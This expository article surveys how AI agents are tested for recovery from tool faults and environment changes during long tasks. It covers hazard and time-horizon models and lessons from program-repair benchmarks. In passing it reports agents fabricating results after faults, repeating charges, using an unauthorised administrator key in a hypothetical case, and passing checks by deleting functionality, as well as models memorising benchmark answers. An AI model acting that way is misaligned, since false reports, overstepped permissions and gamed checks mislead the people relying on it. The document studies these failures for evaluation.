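# Measuring how well AI agents recover from unexpected environments during long tasks

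## What counts as a surprise and what counts as recovery

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools, such as a database search, a command line, a web browser or a payment service, and reading what they return. Most tests of agents assume that every tool works and nothing changes during the task. *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) calls this assumption the "clean interface". In real use, services time out, websites change their layout, and commands sometimes report success without having done anything. Agents usually meet more of these problems on long tasks than on short ones, so their ability to get past them affects how much work people can leave to them.

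Suppose a company asks an agent to renew 40 subscriptions that expire at the end of the month. The agent has tools to list the subscriptions, charge customers through an outside payment service, look up past payments, and update the company's customer records. The first 22 renewals succeed, but the charge call for the 23rd returns a timeout. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) explains that the payment service may have taken the money before the connection dropped, so the confirmation never reached the agent. In that case, sending the charge again would make the customer pay twice.

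The harness is the software between the model and its tools. It runs the tool calls, keeps the history and may retry failed calls or restore lost work by itself. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together. If the harness looks up payment 23 without being asked and finds it settled, a careless model will look careful. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and the replies. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. For example, an agent's last message may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

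### Where surprises come from

A surprise is a state or behaviour of the environment that differs from what the agent's instructions stated or what the agent had reason to expect. The most obvious source is a fault in a tool. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tests agents on nine such faults, including timeouts, refused file permissions, locked databases and truncated query results. For a tool that changes something, when it fails matters as much as how. If an agent is renewing a subscription and the payment service fails before it charges the card, the agent can try again. If the service fails halfway, it may have taken the money without extending the subscription. If only the confirmation is lost, the renewal is complete but the agent doesn't know it.

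The interface can also change while the tool still works. For example, the payment service might rename the field "amount" to "amount_cents". *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) simulates this by rejecting a call with an unknown-argument error, so the agent at least knows where to look. If the service instead kept the old name and changed only the unit from dollars to cents, it would accept the call and charge 12 dollars for a 1,200-dollar renewal.

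Sometimes the environment changes without anything failing. For example, the agent fetches a correct list, and customer 31 cancels online an hour later. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka study this kind of change in a small grid game. Hazards spread to neighbouring cells, conditions shift every 25 steps, and every 100 steps the agent's own actions can become less reliable or more costly.

The remaining source of surprise is the agent's own earlier mistake. For example, at renewal 9 the agent enters the annual price for a customer who pays monthly, and twenty renewals later the totals do not add up. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) gives a real case from a flight search. The agent selected the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, typed "SEA" into it, recognised the problem one step later and reopened the airline's site three steps after that. A surprise can also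 have more than one source. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined runs in which the agent's code crashed after some of its changes to outside services had already taken effect.

Surprises differ, too, in how much the agent can see of them and how long they last. An announced fault comes with an error code or a timeout, whereas a silent fault hides in a normal-looking reply. A later retry gets past a temporary fault, while a permanent one calls for another route or a justified stop. All four combinations, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, also use for their ToolMaze test, can occur in the renewal task:

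| | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| **Announced** | The payment service returns "unavailable" once and works on the next call. | The service has retired the charge function, and every call returns "not found". |
| **Silent** | A payment lookup returns an outdated "unpaid" and the right answer a minute later. | The list tool always returns twenty of the forty subscriptions, as if they were all. |

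The lost confirmation on renewal 23 does not fit neatly into any of these categories. The timeout is announced but the successful charge is silent, so an agent that reads only the error message will mistake a completed payment for a failed one. Whether a surprise is temporary also depends on how long the agent has to finish. An hour-long outage is temporary for an agent that may wait until morning, but probably permanent for one that must finish in twenty steps, the limit that Kaynar and colleagues set.

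### The stages of recovery

Recovery means reaching a correct outcome after a surprise, without causing harm along the way. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, choose a new action, check the result and report truthfully what happened. The renewal run can fail at any of these stages.

With the truncated list, it fails because the agent renews twenty subscriptions and never looks for the others. Kraishan measured noticing separately in six models. Agents treated a tool's reply as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. Some of these reports were justified, because the test environments also produce real errors, but the rate suggests that in some of the 58.8% of trials, agents would have reported a problem even without the wrong value.

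Diagnosis fails when the agent notices the timeout on renewal 23 and concludes that no money has moved. It also fails when the agent treats the error from customer 31's cancelled account as a glitch and reactivates the account. *Work Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes local defects, which need a local repair, from changed conditions, which need a revised plan.

An agent with the right diagnosis can still choose badly. It may suspect that payment 23 went through and have a tool to check, yet send the charge again. Trofimov and Novikov replayed recorded runs in which an agent's code had failed partway and found a harmful continuation in 30 of 143 confirmed cases, a weighted estimate of 24.6% (interval 15.6% to 34.4%). Two thirds of these harmful continuations duplicated something the agent had already done. In others, the agent emptied a shopping cart that had existed before the run or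 ordered the wrong product. Nearly all the confirmed cases come from one shopping application, and Trofimov and Novikov note that a wrong order may be an ordinary planning error that would have happened without the crash. Still, the definition of recovery has to include the absence of harm, because an agent that tries to repair something also changes things.

*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) treats as separate questions whether the agent starts a check, whether the check is reliable and whether the agent repairs an error that it detects. In the renewal run, the agent might look up payment 23, get the outdated "unpaid" and charge again. Or it might correct the price it got wrong at renewal 9 but not the invoice it had already sent with that price. *RITE* (2026), a test of shopping agents, draws on earlier research for this distinction between recognising an error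 and correcting its later effects.

The last stage is the report. If an agent renews 39 subscriptions but reports renewing 40, that is a false success. It may do more damage than an open failure because nobody looks for the missing renewal. Kaynar and colleagues sort final answers into correct, fabricated and honest failure, and 17.3% of their faulted runs ended in fabrication. In one, a file read returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the correct total was $48,750.

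Some recoveries don't visibly go through all five stages. Of the 1,403 errors that Duan and colleagues catalogued, agents recovered from 725, but in 172 of those the trajectory never shows the agent recognising the error. For example, an agent may switch back and forth between two product pages and then pick the one that meets the requirements. A test that required the agent to state the problem explicitly would miss these cases. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once that particular error is gone, even if the agent later fails the task.

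### Outcomes that resemble recovery

A run can end well after a surprise even if the agent didn't recover from anything. Suppose the harness attaches the same reference number to both attempts at charge 23, and the payment service discards repeats. The customer pays once, whether or not the agent understood what happened. This is robustness provided by the payment service and the harness, and a company should probably prefer it to a clever agent. Robustness can also be an accident of the test. In 84 of the 307 runs where Kaynar and colleagues triggered their truncation fault, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the reply had only one row to begin with.

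In other runs, the agent never meets the surprise. It may take a route that bypasses the broken tool, or give up before reaching it. This happened in 118 of the 2,100 faulted runs in the same study. Kraishan's missing-tool fault occurred in only 71% of its trials, because it depended on the agent calling one particular tool. Kraishan dropped the trials without a fault, while Kaynar and colleagues kept them. Keeping such runs mixes avoidance with recovery, but dropping them means that two agents may be scored on different sets of tasks, since each agent's route determines which faults it meets.

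Blind retrying is harder to separate from recovery, because it often works. The temporary faults in the test by Kaynar and colleagues clear with probability one half on each retry, so a simple loop in the harness that retries three times will get past 87.5% of them (1 − 0.5³). A high score on temporary, announced faults is therefore weak evidence that an agent can diagnose anything. Retrying does harm when an action succeeds but its confirmation is lost. In *UndoBench*'s subscription renewal task, a rule that re-sent the charge after any error produced duplicate charges in 60% of trials, although the agents completed every run when the fault was absent.

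### When stopping is the correct result

Suppose instead that the payment service rejects every charge with the error "authentication required" because someone has revoked the company's key. The agent finds an administrator's key in a configuration file. The key works, but nobody has given the agent permission to use it. If no other permitted route exists, the agent should stop and report which subscriptions are paid, which one is in doubt and which ones it never attempted. A test that counts renewals would score an agent that used the key above one that stopped. If a test marks every stop as a failure, an agent that admits it has no result gets the same zero as one that invents a result. Zhu and colleagues therefore count a justified abort as recovery.

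Agents should get only limited credit for stopping, because otherwise their safest strategy would be to give up at the first error. When Kaynar and colleagues denied agents permission to a resource, 78.1% of runs ended in honest failure, which included giving no answer at all, and 6.6% ended in a correct answer, even though every task had a designed alternative path. The honest failures did less damage than a made-up figure would have, but they were not recoveries. To tell a justified stop from a premature one, the tester has to establish before the run whether a permitted route exists.

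### What a comparison would need

Testers can rarely wait for a payment service to fail at the right moment, so most of the controlled evidence comes from fault injection, in which the tester deliberately causes a chosen failure and measures its effect. The tester also runs the same task without the fault, as a control. This clean run shows whether the agent could do the task at all. Sah and colleagues calculate a conditional recovery rate, which is the share of faulted runs that succeed among tasks whose clean run succeeded. Their agents completed 83.5% of clean runs, and the conditional recovery rate was 46.7%. Testers judge success with an oracle, such as a test suite or a check of the database. For the renewal task, the oracle would have to check the payment service's ledger as well as the customer records, since a record can look right when the customer has paid twice.

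Forecasts of how much work agents will do alone often rest on a different measure, the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in March 2025. It is the length of task, in a human expert's working time, at which an agent has a given predicted chance of success, usually 50%. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes, METR estimates how long experts need for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly by timing them, runs each agent six times per task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve is p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the human time, p the predicted chance of success and b the steepness of the decline. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do rather than the time it spends on them, and the agent usually finishes several times faster than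 a person. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds the jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The curve uses only task length and success, not what went wrong during a run, so two agents with the same horizon may differ a good deal in how they handle a lost confirmation.

Recovery scores can also mislead. Suppose two agents each attempt a hundred tasks like the renewal job, once with a fault and once without. The first succeeds on 70 with the fault and 95 without it, while the second succeeds on 60 and 65. If every success under fault falls on a task whose clean run succeeded, the conditional recovery rates are 74% and 92%, so the second agent ranks higher despite completing fewer tasks under fault. But the 65 tasks it completed in clean runs may be the easier ones. Sah and colleagues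 therefore compared their two models on ten tasks that both could do often enough. The smaller model recovered in 54% of cases and the larger in 45%, but with so few tasks, the uncertainty was too large to tell which recovers more often. Results also vary by chance within a single model. In Kraishan's experiment, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time.

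## How recovery changes the odds of finishing a long task

How far a given recovery rate gets an agent depends on how often something goes wrong and on how long the task is. The simplest way to connect the three is to treat a task as n steps that must all end well. Each step goes wrong with chance q, and the agent recovers with chance r. A step therefore ruins the task with chance q(1 − r), and the agent finishes all n steps with probability (1 − q(1 − r))^n. This probability falls to one half at about 0.693/(q(1 − r)) steps, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. For an agent with q = 0.02, which means that one step in fifty goes wrong, the model gives:

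| Recovery rate r | Chance that a step ruins the task | 50% horizon in steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.9 | 0.002 | 346 | 82% |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | 693 | 90% |

Raising the recovery rate from 90% to 95% doubles the horizon, as does raising it from 0% to 50%. Both changes halve the share of errors that the agent fails to recover from, so it gets twice as far before its chance of success falls to 50%. High recovery rates are therefore very valuable, but they are hard to measure precisely. If an agent recovers in 90 of 100 runs with faults, its true recovery rate is probably between 83% and 94%. At q = 0.02, that range corresponds to a horizon of roughly 200 to 600 steps.

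### Ordinary mistakes and surprises

The single error rate q combines the agent's own mistakes with surprises from the environment, but an agent may not handle both equally well. *ReflectPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to reflect on their errors, cites a benchmark on which agents were worse at detecting and recovering from their own errors than at recognising external ones. It is therefore better to give each source its own error rate and add up the rates of errors the agent doesn't recover from. The sum is the hazard rate, the chance of failing permanently in the next step.

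To see how this affects a forecast, suppose an agent makes 0.002 unrecovered mistakes per step, so its horizon is about 346 steps in a test where nothing unexpected happens. In real use, it also meets a surprise on one step in a hundred and recovers from 60% of them. The surprises it doesn't recover from add 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 to the hazard, raising it to 0.006 and cutting the horizon to about 115 steps. If the agent has to renew 40 subscriptions at three tool calls each, or 120 steps, it finishes the job 79% of the time in the test and 49% of the time in real use.

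A forecaster who relies on the calm test will overestimate the horizon by a factor of three. If each new model halves both parts of the hazard, the forecast will have the right growth rate but will predict each horizon about eleven months too early. A factor of three is about 1.6 doublings, and METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measured a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. If a new model halves only its own mistakes, its horizon doubles to 693 steps on the test but grows only from 115 to 138 in use. Later models cannot get past 173 steps in use by making fewer mistakes unless they also handle surprises better. Raising the original agent's recovery from surprises to 90% would increase its horizon in use from 115 to 231 steps without changing its result on the calm test.

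### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) applied a similar model to METR's data. He assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human would need. The probability of success then falls exponentially with task length. An agent completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h), where h is both the half-life and the 50% time horizon, so doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

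The model has only one free parameter, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. Three stretches of work that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed about 51% of the time (0.8³), so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the original data, METR estimated horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given the noise. But METR also reports that 80% horizons are generally about a fifth of 50% horizons, which is further from the prediction.

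Ord took the good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks which must all succeed, and that agents "are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The step model gives a reason to doubt the second inference. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps and never recovers has the same constant hazard, and so the same success curve, as one that errs on 10% of its steps and recovers nine times out of ten. A half-life measures only the errors that remain after recovery, so we can't use it to work out how many errors the agent made.

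### Does the hazard fall as a task goes on?

In a January 2026 blog post, Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull curve exp(−(t/s)^k), to METR's data. The scale s sets how long the agent typically lasts, and the shape k sets how the hazard changes as the task goes on. The hazard is constant if k = 1, as in Ord's model, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1.

Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted this result and abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard. Most agents had a k of about 0.6, so their hazard drops by about a quarter each time the elapsed task time doubles. Humans had a k of 0.37, so their hazard falls more steeply. Newer models lasted longer than older ones, but their k was about the same.

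The shape parameter k matters most far from the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, a constant hazard implies 6% success on four-hour tasks and 93% on six-minute tasks, while k = 0.6 implies 20% and 84%. The agent's 99% horizon would be 52 seconds with a constant hazard and 3 seconds with k = 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons twenty times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which curve is right, so it is not known how long a task these agents could do with 99% reliability.

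A mixture of easy and hard tasks makes the average hazard fall even when no agent improves during a run, so a falling hazard doesn't by itself show that agents settle into a task, learn how its tools fail and get better at recovering. Suppose an agent's hazard is always 0.001 per step on easy tasks and always 0.02 on hard ones, and half the tasks of every length are easy. At the first step its average hazard is 0.0105. By step 100 the agent has failed on most of the hard tasks, so most surviving runs are on easy ones, and the average hazard among them is 0.0034. By step 200 it is 0.0014. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and demographers have known about the effect for decades.

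Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows how differences in difficulty between tasks can hide whether the hazard rises or falls within a task. Zhao's model multiplies each task's hazard by a fixed difficulty and lets the hazard change during the task according to a Weibull shape k. Any k at or above the steepness of METR's logistic curve can then produce that curve, given a suitable spread of difficulties. With a steepness of 0.8, for instance, the success curve would look identical whether the hazard within each task fell slightly (k = 0.8), stayed constant (k = 1) or rose steeply (k = 2). When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, a Weibull fit returned a shape of 0.53, close to the values that Hamilton had found for real agents. More data of the same kind would not distinguish the three cases, because the curve averages over the differences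 between them.

### What repeated runs and checkpoints add

Running the same task twice helps determine how the hazard changes during a task. With a constant hazard, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. The task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is therefore half the ordinary 50% horizon, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. For other hazard shapes, Zhao proves that the horizon shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 1.4 for a rising hazard with k = 2 and 4 for a falling one with k = 0.5. The more often two runs of a task have the same outcome, the less the horizon shrinks and the larger k must be.

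In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian find that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs by one agent on one task in METR's data, the runs all succeeded or all failed. If only chance and task length decided the outcome, the figure would have been about 60%. Zhao's estimates from the same kind of data show no sign of a falling hazard within tasks. In the newer of METR's two data releases, the confidence interval for k lies wholly above 1, which points to a rising hazard, for nine of the ten models with horizons over 100 minutes. This evidence is fragile, though. Runs that METR launched together might have the same outcome because they shared a server problem, and when only runs from different batches are compared, the interval is still wholly above 1 for three of the five models that have enough such runs. When the analysis includes only tasks whose human time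 METR actually measured, the interval is not wholly above 1 for any of the ten.

All of these estimates also assume that the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. For the renewal job, this means the first ten renewals in a list of forty would go as well as a job with only ten. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of small calculations in which each result feeds into the next. An open model, Qwen3-8B, worked through 100 chains eight times at a length of 24 steps and eight times at 48, with the first 24 steps identical. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs but only 573 of 800 long ones. Three further experiments gave the same result, and for a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the gap between the 48-step and 96-step versions was 31.5 percentage points. Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although for Qwen3-8B they added only 144 tokens.

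Zhao also proves that success or failure at the end of a task usually does not reveal this problem, since a model in which every long task starts like a short one can reproduce the same results. Testers therefore have to record at fixed checkpoints whether the run is still correct. Checkpoints also let them compare success at 24 and 48 steps within the same runs. If the hazard does not rise, an agent that gets through 24 steps with probability p should get through 48 with probability at least p². In Zhao's first experiment, the success rate at 48 steps was 49.5 percentage points below p². When the AI model started the second half as a new task from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to the level of the short task.

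These were calculations without tools, and Zhao counted the first wrong result in each run, so the experiments measure how often errors occur, not how often an agent recovers from them. Separating the two requires going through trajectories and recording each error and whether the agent recovered from it, as Duan and colleagues did for their error catalogue. On desktop tasks, they found 588 errors in 304 runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 343 errors in 339 runs of the later Claude Sonnet 4.5, so errors per run fell by nearly half. The share of errors that the agent did not recover from also fell, from 54% to 34%. Together, these changes cut unrecovered errors per run by a factor of three, from 1.05 to 0.35. Better recovery accounted for a large part of this improvement, which a horizon alone would not show.

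### Where the step model breaks down

The step model assumes that all steps are equally risky, that they fail independently, that one recovery rate applies throughout, and that an error does damage immediately or never. None of these assumptions is exactly true, and some deviations from them lengthen the horizon while others shorten it.

An agent's risk of failure is not constant per minute of human time or per agent step. If it were constant per human minute, an agent that succeeds on 90% of two-minute tasks would succeed on only 21% of thirty-minute ones, but Nguyen and Fithian found almost no increase in difficulty over that range. Risk also varies between steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that needed information from a colleague called Alex Turner in a simulated company. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the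 question to someone else and then waited for 81 turns. Of its 98 actions, only the renaming and the message changed anything outside the agent, and those two ruined the run. Similarly, in the renewal job, a charge is much riskier than a lookup. The horizon in steps therefore depends on what the steps are, and a figure from one kind of task does not apply to another.

Steps do not fail independently. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses trajectories in which every step is labeled correct or incorrect. In software engineering tasks, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Part of this gap probably comes from mixing easy and hard tasks, because hard tasks contribute most of the wrong steps and also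 most of the steps that follow them. Earlier errors probably also cause later ones, since Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

Clustered errors are not always worse for the agent than scattered ones, because clustering can leave more runs free of errors. At the software engineering rates, about 4.8% of steps are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random, 25% of 28-step runs would contain none, compared with 42% under the clustering that Rahman and colleagues measured. The runs that do contain errors tend to have several. To use the step model here, one should count each cluster as a single error and measure how often the agent gets out of it.

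How often agents recover from a mistake depends heavily on the environment. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, agents solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall after a first mistake. In software engineering, they overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. In the terminal, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. Duan and colleagues count an error as recovered once it is gone. They found that agents recovered from 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on websites, although different models did the two sets of tasks. Experience within a run may also help. After an agent had recovered from one error, it recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of those of other types.

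Recovery also seems to get harder as the workload grows. *SkillHorizon* (2026), a test that builds long tasks by combining smaller ones, measures how often an agent that fails a check passes it within the next three attempts. Averaged over tasks, this share fell from 84.4% to 69.6% as the workload grew about sixteenfold, so the share of failures without recovery nearly doubled. Even if errors were no more frequent, a horizon calculated from the short workload would be nearly twice as long as it should be for the long one.

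Differences between tasks can make the average misleading in the other direction. Suppose an agent with q = 0.02 recovers from 95% of errors on half its tasks and from 50% on the other half. The formula gives a horizon of 126 steps for its average recovery rate of 72.5%. Its actual horizon over this mix is about 180 steps, because it still completes most of the tasks on which it recovers well at lengths where it fails most of the others. A forecaster would need to know the recovery rate for each kind of task and how common each kind is in the planned work.

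The last assumption is that an error's outcome is settled by the end of the step, but an error can sit unnoticed in the agent's notes or in a database. Wang and colleagues used a language model to trace the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before an error became visible was 67% of the run's length. The figures leave out errors that agents repaired quickly, because all the runs failed, but they show that an agent can have plenty of time to find a fatal error.

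To represent this, Wang and colleagues add a third state between success and failure, in which a run carries an error but can still recover. For example, an agent that notices the wrong price at renewal 10 can still correct it before the invoices go out. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with chance q, and a run with an error recovers with chance r or fails irreversibly with chance b. With q = 0.03 and b = 0.05, the chance of avoiding irreversible failure for 100 steps is about 11% if the agent never recovers and about 64% if r is 0.25. At r = 0.25, the agent eventually recovers from five in six errors, and putting that share into the simple formula gives a similar 61%. The three-state model also accounts for how quickly the agent recovers. If recovery takes twice as long on average (r = 0.125), the agent recovers from only 71% of errors, and its chance of getting through 100 steps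 drops to a little under half.

Duan and colleagues found that recovery took a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on websites, but the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps, respectively. Extra steps take time and bring their own risks. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can stretch a task from twenty operations to eighty.

An agent can repair every recorded error and still fail the task. In the step model, by contrast, a run succeeds if and only if the agent repairs every error. Among the 727 runs with errors that Duan and colleagues examined, agents completed 60.0% of the tasks when they had repaired every recorded error, 18.0% when they had repaired some and 20.6% when they had repaired none. Some unrepaired errors evidently did not affect the result, and some runs failed for reasons that were not recorded as errors. The r in the formula therefore has to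 be estimated from how the runs ended, not from the share of errors that an agent repairs.

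## What program repair benchmarks teach about scoring a fix

A tester who estimates recovery from how runs end needs an oracle, which is a way to distinguish correct results from those that only look correct. Researchers in automated program repair, who build tools that fix bugs without human help, faced this problem long before language models could write patches. Their tools usually take a program and a test suite with at least one failing test, and must produce a patch (a change to the code) that makes every test pass. In *Automatic Software Repair*, Monperrus (2018) distinguishes two oracles within the test suite. The failing tests are the bug oracle, which shows whether the bug is still there. The tests that already passed are the regression oracle, which shows whether the patch broke anything else.

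### How an old bug becomes a test

Repair benchmarks mostly consist of bugs that developers have already fixed, so the tester knows that a fix exists. *Empirical Review of Java Program Repair Tools* (Durieux and Martinez, 2019) used Defects4J, long the standard benchmark for Java, which then had 395 bugs from six open-source projects. The benchmark's makers searched each project's history for changes that fixed a reported bug. They ran the tests on the fixed version, then undid the fix and ran them again to confirm that the bug made at least one test fail. They also removed unrelated edits from each fix, which can accidentally make a task easier. In one case, the buggy version already contains a helper method, "isNegativeZero", that has part of the fix's logic.

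*SWE-bench* (2023) applies the same method to language models, with 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects on GitHub. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), each task comes from a code change that the project's maintainers had accepted, and that both resolved a reported issue and changed the tests. Test runs confirmed that some tests failed before the change and passed after it. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch succeeds only if the failing tests now pass and the regression tests still pass. In 2023 the best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

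Hiding the tests was an improvement because the older repair tools could run the tests any number of times while searching for a patch, and their developers often judged the finished patch by the same tests.

### Patches that pass the tests and are wrong

GenProg, the best known of the early tools, randomly deletes statements from a program or copies in statements from elsewhere in the same code. It runs the tests on each variant and builds on those that pass more tests. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar tools in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They call a patch plausible if the patched program gives the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if the patch removes the defect.

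| Tool | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (only removes functionality) | none | 27 | 3 |

Most of the implausible patches passed because the test scripts were carelessly written. Some scripts ignored the program's output and checked only that it ended with exit code 0, which usually means it finished normally. The plausible but incorrect patches passed because the tests covered too little. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 only removed functionality, for example by deleting a block of code or leaving a function early. Some plausible patches opened new security holes. Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, and it did at least as well as the other three.

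They also added tests that exposed the incorrect patches and reran GenProg on those bugs, and it produced no patches. The better tests eliminated the false successes but did not help GenProg find correct patches, perhaps because it could produce few of them. A later tool could in principle produce correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could produce only 3 of those patches.

An agent can remove functionality too. If the oracle for the renewal job checks only that no customer in the records has an expired subscription, an agent could pass by deleting every customer whose payment failed.

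Java tools had the same problem. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), three tools produced patches for 47 of 224 Defects4J bugs, and manual inspection showed that most of the patches were wrong. Manual inspection is slow and depends on the inspector's judgement, so Smith, Barr and colleagues used a second set of tests instead in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). Their 998 buggy programs were student solutions to six small programming assignments. The course instructor had written one test suite from the assignment text. A program generated most of the other, which covers every branch of a model solution. GenProg and RSRepair (then called TrpAutoRepair) used only the instructor's tests to produce patches. Every patch passed all of those tests by definition, but the median patch passed only 75% of the held-out tests.

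Smith and colleagues call this overfitting, the machine learning term for a model that fits its training examples and fails on new ones. Patches overfitted more when the tools had fewer tests. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break held-out behaviour as to fix it. The students' own fixes overfitted about as much as the tools' patches. The model solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the 75% may not hold for larger software. But repairing something that mostly works is probably also risky for an agent late in a long task, when there is a lot of finished work to damage.

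### Tools that fit one benchmark

A tool can also overfit to a whole benchmark. Of the 24 Java repair tools that Durieux and Martinez surveyed, 22 had been evaluated on Defects4J. To see whether the results held elsewhere, they ran 11 tools on Defects4J and four other benchmarks, making 23,551 repair attempts on 2,141 bugs over 314 days of computing time. The tools together produced patches that passed the tests for 47% of the Defects4J bugs, compared with 10% to 30% of the bugs in the other benchmarks. These figures don't show how many of the patches were correct.

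Durieux and Martinez suspect that developers had debugged their tools on Defects4J. On average, 21% of attempts on Defects4J ended in an error, compared with 53% and 65% on two other collections of bugs from real projects. But errors can't fully explain why the tools patched a larger share of the bugs in Defects4J. On the two benchmarks of very small programs, fewer than 5% of attempts ended in an error, yet the tools patched only 21% and 30% of the bugs. Defects4J may also contain more bugs that these tools can fix.

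An agent's harness can overfit in the same way. If its developers tune the retry rules on one set of injected faults, a high score on that set is weak evidence that the agent will recover from other faults.

Language models raise a further problem because their training data may include the fixes. In 2024, OpenAI had experts review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and published the 500 best as SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explained why the company had stopped reporting results. Its reviewers had examined 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve reliably in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the benchmark. In one task, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name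 fails.

OpenAI also found that every model it probed could reproduce some of the fixes or task descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter that the task description did not explicitly specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Passing a test with an unstated requirement like this may be better evidence of memory than of skill.

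OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The top pass rate on that part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests rejected correct fixes, while others accepted incomplete ones. By the lower of OpenAI's two counts, 27.4% of the tasks were broken, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Small differences between the strongest models on either benchmark therefore mean little. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing, instead of having tasks taken from project histories.

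### When an outside change breaks working code

The bugs in these benchmarks are in the program itself, whereas many of an agent's surprises come from outside. The closest equivalent in program repair is a dependency update, where a new version of a library maintained by other people can break code that worked the day before. *BUMP* (Reyes, Gamage and colleagues, 2024) collects 571 cases, from 153 Java projects, in which changing a single version number makes the project fail to build or fail its tests. In one case, updating a reporting library from version 6.18.1 to 6.19.1 made the compiler reject an integer where the code now needed a decimal number.

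Reyes and colleagues stored each project before and after the update, with everything needed to run it offline, so other researchers can reproduce the same breakage years later. This would be impossible with a live payment service. They also ran both versions three times on Linux and three times on Windows to rule out failures that happen by chance.

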